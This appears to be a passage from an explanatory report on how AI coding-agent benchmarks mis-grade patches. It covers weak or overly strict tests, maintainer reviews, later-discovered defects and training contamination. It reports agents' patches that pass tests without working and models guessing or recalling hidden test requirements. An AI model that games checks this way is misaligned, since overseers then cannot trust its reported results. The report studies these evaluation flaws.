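The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, compared with OpenAI's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted tasks that its reviewers judged to be broken, while Dan and colleagues counted every task that they removed or edited individually, and many of the edits were minor. The largest group in the table, the 228 repairs to grading software or environments, includes tasks edited only to run the relevant tests instead of the repository's full suite. Another 15 tasks received new wording that fixed no defect. The top two rows and the row for tests that miss part of the change correspond most closely to OpenAI's categories. Together they contain 190 tasks, or 26%, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two sets may not contain the same tasks.

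The engineers edited faulty descriptions and usually discarded tasks with faulty tests. They never changed a hidden test to match a description. In one repaired task, the agent has to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instructions and reported the name of its folder, `Sample.app`. The correct answer in the test was `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. The new description includes an instruction to remove it.

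Dan and colleagues checked repairs like this one by *blind re-implementation*. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the edited description. They added the edit to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is much better evidence than running the reference patch, because the tests came with that patch and it passes them even if the description is useless. But one success shows only that the description was enough for one engineer, and another correct solution might still fail. The check also cannot detect weak tests, since a good solution passes those too.

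Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, resolved all but four of the V2 tasks (99.4%). The lowest-scoring of the eleven systems, built on Claude Haiku 5.5, resolved 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. The repairs explain part of the rise from the original benchmark. Dan and colleagues followed up 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Every agent they had tried on the old versions had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. But V2 also omits 89 tasks, and its repaired descriptions give the agent more information. Its scores also come from newer models, under stricter controls on network access and grading. No single comparison separates the effects of these changes.

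The top V2 scores show that almost nothing in the benchmark now stops a strong agent from passing, but they are weaker evidence that the passing patches are correct. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, and tests that missed part of the change were the main reason for discarding or repairing only 34 tasks. Studies that looked specifically for weak tests have found many more.

### Regrading old patches with better tests

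For *UTBoost*, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks. They ran these tests on the reference patches and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers examined the code and the test. They found 36 tasks whose original tests were inadequate, 26 of them in Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. The new tests and the corrections to the harness together exposed 345 wrong patches across the two benchmarks.

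These errors were enough to change the rankings. On Verified, Amazon's agent had scored 55.0% and an agent called devlo had scored 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%. The method can only examine tasks that at least one agent has passed, and a patch that passes the new tests may still fail on an input they don't cover.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. Its system first wrote tests for code that the reference patch affected but the existing tests never ran. Then a language model wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and the system added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 Verified agents, or 19.8%. The *UTBoost* tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The tests in the original SWE-Bench Pro,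 a harder benchmark, were no better. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, the new tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points.

Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. When the researchers inspected the new tests by hand, they found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required behaviour specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

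It isn't always clear whether a test is too weak or too strict. One Django task changes how the program passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password `secret`. The stronger test uses a number, and 25 patches fail it because they don't convert the password to text. Those patches are wrong if a careful programmer should have expected numeric passwords, but one could also argue that the request never covered them and the new test is too strict.

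Differences in how studies define a wrong patch may explain much of their disagreement. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu generated tests that exposed differences from the reference patch, but counted a patch as wrong only if it violated the expected behaviour. They found that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026). *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports 26.8%, but it counts a patch as wrong if any test can be found that the patch fails and the reference patch passes. By that rule, a date fix that converts every time to UTC would be wrong even if the maintainers would have been happy with it. The studies also examined different agents and searched with different amounts of effort, so the gap between 7.8% and 26.8% doesn't show the effect of any one of these differences.

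#### Finding correct patches among the failures

Showing that a test is too strict is harder than showing that it is too lenient. A single input can expose a wrong patch that passed, but a patch that fails may simply be wrong. Aggarwal and Hu addressed this by loosening the tests for the Verified tasks that both of their language models had flagged as too strict. On tasks whose status earlier reviews and agent results had largely settled, the two models together had caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to remove requirements missing from the task description. The old code still had to fail the edited tests, and the reference patch had to pass them. Aggarwal and Hu then ran the edited tests on 2,186 patches that had originally failed only the tests of the requested change, and 61% passed.

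Loosening a test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. The higher rate on the flagged tasks is good evidence that many of those tests had been rejecting correct patches. But the 61% is an upper bound on the share of correct patches, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the new tests no longer check.

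If all of those patches counted as successes, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median gain of 45, or 9 percentage points. *SWE-ABS* lowered the top 30 agents' scores by an average of 14.6 points. Both corrections are uncertain and depend on language models to edit or write tests. Still, they suggest that errors in the two directions cancel much of each other's effect on the average score. An agent's score can therefore be roughly right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Those wrong verdicts still matter to someone who wants to use one patch or learn from one failure.

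### How wrong verdicts change a score

A short formula relates an agent's measured resolve rate to its true success rate. Let *p* be the share of the agent's patches that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct patch passes, and *f* the chance that a wrong patch passes. Correct patches that pass then make up *p* × *s* of the total. Wrong patches make up 1 − *p* of the total, and a fraction *f* of them pass. The measured rate *q* is the sum of the two:

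*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that 85% of correct patches pass the tests and 10% of wrong ones do, so *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.10. An agent whose patches are correct 60% of the time scores 0.51 + 0.04, or 55%. One whose patches are correct 80% of the time scores 0.68 + 0.02, or 70%. The tests shrink the 20-point gap to 15 points because they multiply every difference by *s* − *f*, here 0.75. Expected scores can range only from 10%, for an agent that gets everything wrong, to 85%, for a perfect one.

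Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With a measured rate of 55%, this gives 0.45/0.75, or 60%, which is the correct rate. The formula is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses it to correct scores that language models assign. It fails if *s* equals *f*, because correct and wrong patches then pass equally often and the score carries no information about the agent.

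#### Estimating the two error rates

Published error rates are easy to mistake for *f*. *SWE-ABS* reports that 19.8% of *passing* patches were wrong, whereas *f* is the share of *wrong* patches that pass. These two rates can differ widely. The top agent in that study, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the stronger tests. If those tests were right and every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, then 37.8% of its patches were wrong, and 16.6 of those 37.8 points had passed the original tests. That makes *f* about 44%. If some of the patches that failed the original tests were correct, *f* was even higher. Strong agents tend to make the subtle mistakes that weak tests miss.

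Datacurve, whose own benchmark, DeepSWE, competes with SWE-Bench Pro, tried to measure both rates for Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve ran ten combinations of models and settings three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch worked. Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, so *s* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.085. The corresponding rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. *Veritas* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that DeepSWE's grading is that accurate. It audited the graders of six benchmarks, including DeepSWE, and confirmed some defects that rejected good work and a larger number that accepted bad work.

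Under the formula, Datacurve's figures for Pro also give the best model an impossible true rate of 106%. With *s* = 0.76, no agent should score much above 76% on the original benchmark, but this model scored 80.3%. Thirty tasks may have been too small a sample, or the judge may have made mistakes. The model's correct patches may also have passed more often than those of the agents Datacurve tested, because it was better at guessing what the tests required or had seen the answers.

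#### When the error rates differ between agents

The formula can correct a comparison only if it uses the right error rates for each agent. Suppose agents A and B both have a true rate of 60%, and *f* is 0.10 for both. Agent A usually picks the same names and formats as the project's programmers, so 95% of its correct patches pass. Agent B's code is equally good, but it picks different names and formats more often, so only 80% of its correct patches pass. A scores 61% and B scores 52%. If a team corrects both scores with the average values, *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.10, it gets 68% for A and 56% for B. The correction widens the gap from 9 points to 12, even though the two agents have the same true rate.

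Applying the same correction to every agent also leaves the ranking unchanged, because a higher original score always gives a higher corrected score. In the *SWE-ABS* results, TRAE originally led live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro by 78.8% to 77.4%. On the stronger tests, TRAE fell behind, scoring 62.2% to live-SWE-agent's 65.4%. By the same calculation as before, about 44% of TRAE's wrong patches had passed the original tests, compared with about 35% of live-SWE-agent's, so no single value of *f* could have corrected the ranking.

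Separate error rates for each agent would solve the problem in principle, but estimating them takes a lot of careful review. Suppose reviewers identify 40 correct patches by one agent and find that 34 of them pass. Their estimate of *s* is 0.85, with a 95% interval of about 0.71 to 0.93. If the agent's measured rate is 55% and *f* is known to be 0.10, its true rate could be from about 54% to 74%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in *f* or in the measured rate. The uncertainty also grows quickly as the tests get worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected estimate is proportional to 1/(*s* − *f*)², so halving the gap between the two pass rates quadruples the variance.

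Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found both problems in a study of chatbot answers. An automatic scorer checked responses to six kinds of prompt for unsupported claims. It agreed with a separate language model on 92% of all responses, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable answers, depending on the prompt. For one pair of prompts, the scorer's rates of flagged responses differed by 11.3 percentage points. Correcting each prompt's rate separately reduced the difference to 3.2 points, but the interval, from −14.6 to +19.7, was too wide to be useful. When the separate model labelled the same responses directly, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

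A team comparing two coding agents can check the test verdicts by reading the patches. If the agents attempt the same 50 tasks and get different verdicts on 10, reading the 20 patches from those tasks will show how much of the gap between the agents comes from wrong verdicts. The team should also read a random sample of patches from the other 40 tasks, because both agents will have passed some tasks that only one of them solved.

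## What maintainers and later bug reports add to the tests

A team that checks test verdicts by reading patches has to decide whether a good patch is one that passes the tests, one that maintainers would merge, or one that keeps the software working for its users. A patch can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose an agent fixes `parse_date` by writing 200 lines of code to read time zones, although the calendar library already has a function for that. The patch passes both tests, but the maintainers would probably reject it because they would have to update two pieces of code whenever they changed how the library handles time zones.

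The fix that the maintainers did merge could fail in use. It keeps the time zone when the text has one and leaves other times unchanged. Python raises an error when a program sorts times with zones together with times without them. So a calendar that lists the day's meetings in order would have worked before the fix, but would crash after it on any day with both kinds of time. Neither test catches this because each checks only one time, and a reviewer could easily miss it.

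A patch can also fail an earlier standard and meet a later one. The 200-line patch might run for years without trouble, and a good patch can fail a test because of a function's name. The standards also differ in how long they take to apply. A test run takes minutes of computer time, a review takes part of a maintainer's day, and a defect may take months to show up.

### Maintainers review agents' patches

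In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the first two standards. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for the 95 Verified tasks from those projects. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

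The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real pull request, in private copies of the old code. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable. They also reviewed 47 of the human reference patches. METR did not tell them whether a person or an agent had written a patch.

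The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had already merged all of them. On average, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

#### Adjusting for the human patches

METR used the 68% as a baseline. If maintainers accept only 68% of patches that were good enough to merge, they would also accept about 68% of an agent's patches if all of them were equally good. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because every reference patch passes the tests.

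After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without it. Together, the two gaps imply that about 57.6% of the agents' patches passed the tests and about 22.7% satisfied a maintainer, or 33.4% after the adjustment.

The adjustment uses the Rogan–Gladen formula with *s* = 0.68 and *f* = 0, which assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the agents' patches that had passed the tests, and dividing by 0.68 gives a corrected share of 58%. If maintainers also accepted one in ten bad patches, the corrected share would be 51%, so assuming that they accept none favors the agents.

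The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, 32 of which were accepted. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap runs from about 15 to 29 points. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence of its size.

#### Why the maintainers said no

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue, contained bugs, or broke code elsewhere in the project. These are false accepts by the tests. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The gap comes from both errors in the tests and the maintainers' stricter standard.

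The reasons patches fell short varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without working properly. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

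Agents had to pass review with their first draft, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers of the calendar library asked for a clearer variable name before they merged the date fix, so the first version of that fix would have counted as a rejection under METR's rule. METR partly addressed this by also counting a patch as a success if maintainers judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Even by that standard, the agents scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. METR expects better prompts could remove many of the remaining quality problems, and it does not claim that agents are incapable of passing a review.

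The reviews also differed somewhat from normal code review. The projects' automated checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. But the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and lowered the agents' adjusted scores.

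The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. METR found only weak evidence on whether the gap was growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

#### One wrong rejection in 27

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). In OpenAI's audit of hard Verified tasks, by contrast, over half of the tasks had tests that could reject correct patches.

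These figures are less contradictory than they look. METR counted only cases in which the tests rejected an agent's acceptable patch. Many agents that fail a task with a faulty test would also have failed a fair one. OpenAI had also chosen tasks that were especially likely to have faulty tests.

METR's sample is also small. An acceptance rate of one in 27 failed patches is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 18%. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of all the failed patches, the adjusted gap would shrink by about two points. METR's own correction also changed little. At 18%, the gap would shrink by about 11 points, to roughly 13. Wrong rejections by the tests could therefore account for some of the gap, but probably not all.

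### Writing the maintainer's standards down in advance

Maintainers can't read every patch from every new model, and METR's reviewers often disagreed with decisions their own projects had made. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has maintainers write down their standards when they create a task, then grades every patch against that list. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses larger tasks and stricter criteria.

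The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into *blockers*, conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it, and *non-blockers*, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. A patch that meets them all scores the total weight of the criteria it satisfies, using weights the maintainer chose. For example, if it misses non-blockers that carry 20% of the weight, it scores 80%. The share of a model's patches that a maintainer would merge, by the benchmark's criteria, is therefore equal to or a little higher than the model's average score.

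Hidden tests check the code's behaviour. Build and style tools check that it compiles and follows the project's format, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Another check limits which files a patch may change and how much it may change them. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the old code, as fail-to-pass tests do.

FrontierCode can also use a language model to adapt the hidden tests to the names and wording in the agent's patch before the harness runs them, so that a patch isn't rejected over a name. An agent that corrected pylint's diagrams without writing a function called `get_annotation` could then pass. However, the model might change a test too much and let a wrong patch through. Task authors try to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution, and also check whether a valid solution that differs from the reference fails.

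A task from jsonschema, a C++ project, shows what these criteria can catch. The agent has to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used `LOG_WARNING()` for only the first line of each multi-line warning and wrote the other lines directly to the stream.

The user sees the right text, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker. A test of current behaviour cannot detect the problem because it appears only after that change.

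#### Stricter criteria and the latest scores

FrontierCode 2.0 has 43% more blockers than the earlier version and puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which covers requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the existing code. If a bug reported in one place also exists in closely related code, a thorough agent fixes both. In the calendar library, a patch that corrected `parse_date` might fail because a similar function, `parse_time`, still dropped the time zone. Another maintainer might prefer a separate pull request for `parse_time` and object to a patch that changed both. An agent can only infer the maintainer's preference from the request and the project's past practice.

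At the October launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Grok 4.7 came next with 28.6%, and Kimi K3 was last of the eight models with 17.7%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the comparison from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Strong agents pass nearly every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2, but we can't attribute the contrast with FrontierCode to maintainers' standards alone, because the tasks are different. Even between FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0, the average reference solution grew by 89% in lines of code. The same eight models scored 43.9% to 54.6% on version 1.1 and 17.7% to 45.5% on version 2.0. Version 2.0 therefore separates strong and weak models much better, though it isn't clear how much of this comes from the stricter criteria and how much from the larger tasks.

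The version in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* has 132 tasks, so a score near 45% can have a standard error of up to about four points. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Lu and colleagues also planned to keep the tasks private so that models could not train on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to check the criteria.

A fixed list of blockers makes grading more consistent, but it still reflects the judgment of the people who wrote it. A second maintainer would probably have chosen somewhat different blockers. A high FrontierCode score is good evidence that an agent can meet demanding standards of this kind, but weaker evidence that any particular project would merge its work.

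### Defects that surface after the merge

A maintainer who merges a patch expects it to keep working, but is sometimes wrong. A contributor to pytest once changed how the tool recognises a virtual environment, a folder that holds the packages installed for one project. The new code looked for a marker file that Python normally puts there. The change had tests, passed review and was merged. But conda, a popular package manager, did not create the marker file, so pytest began collecting test files from inside installed packages. The problem surfaced 23 days after the merge, and a second pull request fixed it two days later.

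*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents Foresight-SWE, a benchmark built from 212 pairs of pull requests like these. In each pair, the second pull request repairs a defect that the first introduced. The pairs come from 35 projects in four programming languages, and half the repairs came at least 88 days after the original change.

To find the pairs, the researchers looked for comments in which programmers named the pull request that had caused a bug. When they found none, they took the lines that a bug fix had changed and identified the pull request that had written them. This produced 11,609 candidate pairs. They used language models to screen out pairs in which the second pull request mainly added a feature or only reversed the first, and pairs whose defect nobody could reasonably have anticipated. They then ran the tests and kept a pair only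 if the second pull request's tests failed on the code as the first had left it and passed after the repair. After a further check of the task descriptions, 492 pairs remained, from which they selected the 212.

The agent attempts the first pull request as an ordinary replay task, with no hint of the later defect, and the harness then runs the tests from both pull requests. Across eleven models, agents resolved an average of 60.7% of the original tasks, but they both resolved the task and avoided the known defect in only 14.8% of cases, or about a quarter of the tasks they resolved.

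Patel and colleagues also gave five of the models a description of the defect and asked them to repair it. The models succeeded 91.2% of the time.

| Model | Resolved the original task | Resolved it and avoided the defect | Repaired the defect when told of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.8% | 24.5% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 92.0% | 20.8% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 58.5% | 18.9% | 85.8% |
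| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 18.4% | 94.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.9% | 17.0% | 86.3% |
| **Average of the five** | **74.5%** | **19.9%** | **91.2%** |

The agents could evidently write most of the repairs, but they usually failed to notice that one was needed. The difference between 19.9% and 91.2% overstates this failure of foresight, though, because agents that weren't told of the defect also had more work to do. They had to make the original change as well as the repair, while agents that were told started from the project's later code, which already contained the complete original change. Half of the repairs changed 15 lines or fewer, compared with a median of 99 lines for the original changes. The five models resolved 74.5% of the original tasks, so even perfect foresight would have raised their scores only to that level, which is still far above 19.9%.

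Agents did worse on defects that return a wrong answer without raising an error. They resolved the task and avoided the defect 12.5% of the time in these cases, compared with 18.5% when the defect would have raised an error.

#### When the reference patch is wrong

Every reference patch in Foresight-SWE passed its tests and satisfied the people who merged it, but fails the tests that came with the later repair. Merging therefore doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct. An agent that repeats the reference patch's mistake gets full credit on an ordinary replay task, because the tests were written before anyone had noticed the mistake. If a study counts any difference in behaviour from the reference patch as an error, an agent can lose credit for avoiding the mistake.

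Cognition, which built FrontierCode, found problems in merged code too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project had accepted. Cognition reports that its audits often found unusual cases that the original code had mishandled. In one project, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. But a reference solution can differ for other reasons, such as a change in what the task covers, so the 80% isn't an error rate.

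Foresight-SWE doesn't provide an error rate for merged patches either, because its builders searched specifically for defects and could find only those that somebody had noticed, repaired and covered with a test. A team that makes replay tasks from its own history can at least look for later fixes to the same lines and add the tests from those fixes to the grader. This works better for older pull requests, because a change merged last month may have a defect that nobody has reported yet.

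### Is it fair to expect agents to notice what reviewers missed?

Foresight-SWE isn't a fair comparison between agents and people, because it includes only cases in which the original programmers' code had the defect. Those programmers would score 0%, so the agents' 14.8% doesn't show that agents have more foresight than people. A fair comparison would also have to include changes that people got right and agents got wrong.

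Hindsight is another difficulty. Patel and colleagues used a language model to judge which defects a programmer could have anticipated, but it did so after the repair had revealed the answer. Conda does not create a certain file, which seems an obvious thing to check once someone has complained about it, but beforehand it was one of many facts about other programs that might have mattered.

The later tests may also reject some agents that foresaw the problem. Suppose the calendar's maintainers stop the sorting crash by treating times without a zone as UTC, and add a test for that. An agent might have foreseen the crash and prevented it by assuming the user's local time instead, which is reasonable but fails the test. The 91.2% success rate doesn't rule this out, because a description of the repair can reveal which solution the maintainers wanted. Conversely, an agent can avoid a defect by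 luck if it solves the original task in a different way.

Even so, the agents seem to have been capable of catching many of the defects. In one task, the agent had to change the order in which a Python library performed two steps when it built a class. Users of the library often supplied one of the inputs as a generator, which produces its values only once. In the new order, the library read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. All eleven models made this mistake. A single line that stored the values on the first read was enough to fix it. This limit on generators is basic Python knowledge, and an agent could have tried the new code with a generator.

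GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also did better when the prompt asked them to consider unusual cases and details missing from the description. The rate at which they resolved the task and avoided the defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.5% for Claude Opus 5, while both resolved only about two percentage points fewer of the original tasks. These agents could evidently foresee some of the defects but did not look for them unless asked. The same prompt made Claude Sonnet 5 worse. It resolved 44.8% of the original tasks instead of 59.9%, and it both resolved the task and avoided the defect in 13.7% of cases instead of 17.0%. Prompts that asked agents to review their own work also had mixed effects.

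Looking for unstated problems can lead an agent to change too much. In one task, the original fix to aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, had not clearly distinguished closing a connection from releasing it for reuse. With the extra prompt, Claude Opus 5 made that distinction, as the later repair did, but it also tidied up other code and so failed the original tests. Foresight-SWE does not penalize needless precautions that break no tests, although a maintainer might well reject a patch full of them.

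It is reasonable to judge an agent's patch by whether it works in use, since a calendar crash is just as bad for the user if the reviewers also missed the fault. But a missed defect is not necessarily a sign of poor judgment by the agent. A team can assess the patch and the agent's judgment separately by grading the patch with the later tests, then checking whether the repository, the task description or ordinary knowledge of the language gave the agent enough information to predict the failure.

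## Solutions the model saw in training

An agent can also pass a replay task because its model was trained on the solution. The calendar library's time zone fix became public when the maintainers merged it, and AI companies train their models on large amounts of public code. If the training data included the fix, the agent may reproduce it from memory without being able to work it out. *Training contamination* means that a model's training data included tasks or solutions later used to test it.

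Training data can reveal a solution to different degrees. A model that has seen only the library's old code may know which file contains `parse_date`. If it has also seen the issue, it may know the cause of the bug, because users often identify it in the comments. The merged code and the pull request contain the fix. A published benchmark entry reveals even more, because it contains the description, the reference patch and the grading tests together.

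The merged code is probably the most common source of these solutions. Training sets usually include a recent copy of each repository, so the model has seen the code after the fix, while the task gives the agent the code from before it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of bug-fixing tasks, including SWE-bench Verified. Over 85% of the repositories behind those tasks were in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, and more than half of the fixes were still present in later versions of the repositories.

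### General knowledge and knowledge of the fix

Knowing Django well helps a model fix new bugs as much as the ones in a test, and a programmer hired to work on Django would know it too, so this knowledge alone doesn't make the model contaminated. Memory of a particular fix helps only with a problem that somebody has already solved.

OpenAI describes a less clear case, a Verified task about Django web forms that edit several database records at once. The hidden tests require a new option, `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it had been given might be older. It predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

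The task is set before Django 4.1 added the `edit_only` option, when nobody could have looked up its name. An agent may fairly use anything a programmer could have known when the task's old code was current. Later information about the change being tested gives away part of the answer, even if the model learned it from the release notes and never saw the patch. Knowing about `edit_only` would be fair in a test that asked an agent to build a website with Django 4.1, since anyone who uses that version might know it.

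GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one. Contamination matters most on tasks like these, where the tests check for something the description leaves out. Two agents may be equally good at fixing the problem, but only the one whose model memorized the required name will pass.

### Asking a model for the patch

The most direct way to detect contamination is to ask the model for the solution without showing it the code. OpenAI automated this for every Verified task, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and could try different prompts over up to 15 turns. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its own prompts.

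All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned the corrected pattern for valid Django usernames, along with the exact line numbers of the change, which nobody could work out from an ID. GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a description saying that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. Its answer included the line `if username is None or password is None`, as in the reference patch. A good programmer might have guessed the username check from that description, but the password check is harder to guess.

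The example from Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. The model named the right file and method in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the reference patch deleted those lines, so they were in the old code, and the prompt had already said that the change stopped a certain automatic conversion. So a model that had memorised only the old file could have given much the same answer.

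OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts split each Verified task description into small pieces, showed them to the model one at a time, and looked for correct details that they had not yet revealed. For every model tested, they found such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recall of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% is better evidence that the model had seen the solution, because the 65% includes tasks on which the model named an affected file or function, which it might have done from general knowledge of the repository.

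A model's failure to recite a patch is weak evidence that seeing the patch in training didn't help it, because the patch may still be easier for the model to write once it has the code.

#### Looking for memory in ordinary patches

It takes less work to compare the patches an agent writes during a normal test with the reference patches. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened three SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. *Benchmark Contamination*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a screen in which a model estimates the probability that each patch came from memory. The model checks for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounts similarities that any competent solution would have.

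Wu and colleagues point out that similarity to the original fix can mislead, because a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently, or arrive at the same code from the description. They examined 61 tasks that ten leading agents had all solved and whose fixes the models had probably not seen. In 21 of them, the description directly hinted at the solution.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes running the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will come out the same each time. But if a bug has only one sensible one-line fix, a good agent will write that line in every session even if it hasn't memorised it.

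### Comparing familiar tasks with less familiar ones

To tell memory from skill, researchers need to compare a model's results with how well it would do on similar tasks it hadn't seen. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) makes this comparison in two of its three tests.

In the first test, ten models received an issue and the name of its repository, but no code, and had to name a file that the fix changed. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53% on tasks from popular repositories outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and pandas. Some issues mention the file, but the models still did better on Verified after Liang and colleagues excluded those issues.

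This gap has other possible explanations. Some repositories have a more predictable layout than others. OpenAI's reviewers also chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess even if the model never saw the fix in training.

For the second test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the reference patch had changed. They gave the model the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions, and asked it to write those functions. They measured what share of runs of five consecutive *tokens* (words, symbols or parts of words) also appeared in the project's corrected version. The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks and 18.2% on mostly newer issues from the same repositories. This is more convincing than the first test, because a model that was merely familiar with Django's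 style should have done about as well on newer Django issues. The newer tasks may still have differed in other ways.

The third test gave the models only the lines just before a changed passage and asked them to continue. Depending on the model, the continuation exactly matched at least one changed passage on 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers ran this test only on Verified. Many of its fixes also change only a line or two, and a model will sometimes get a short line right by chance.

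### Disguising the repository

Researchers can also change how a task looks and see whether the agent still solves it. Chen and colleagues reworded the description, renamed the repository's files, functions and classes, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what that code did. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looks. The software translates the agent's edits back before running the original tests.

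| Model | Original tasks | With all four changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
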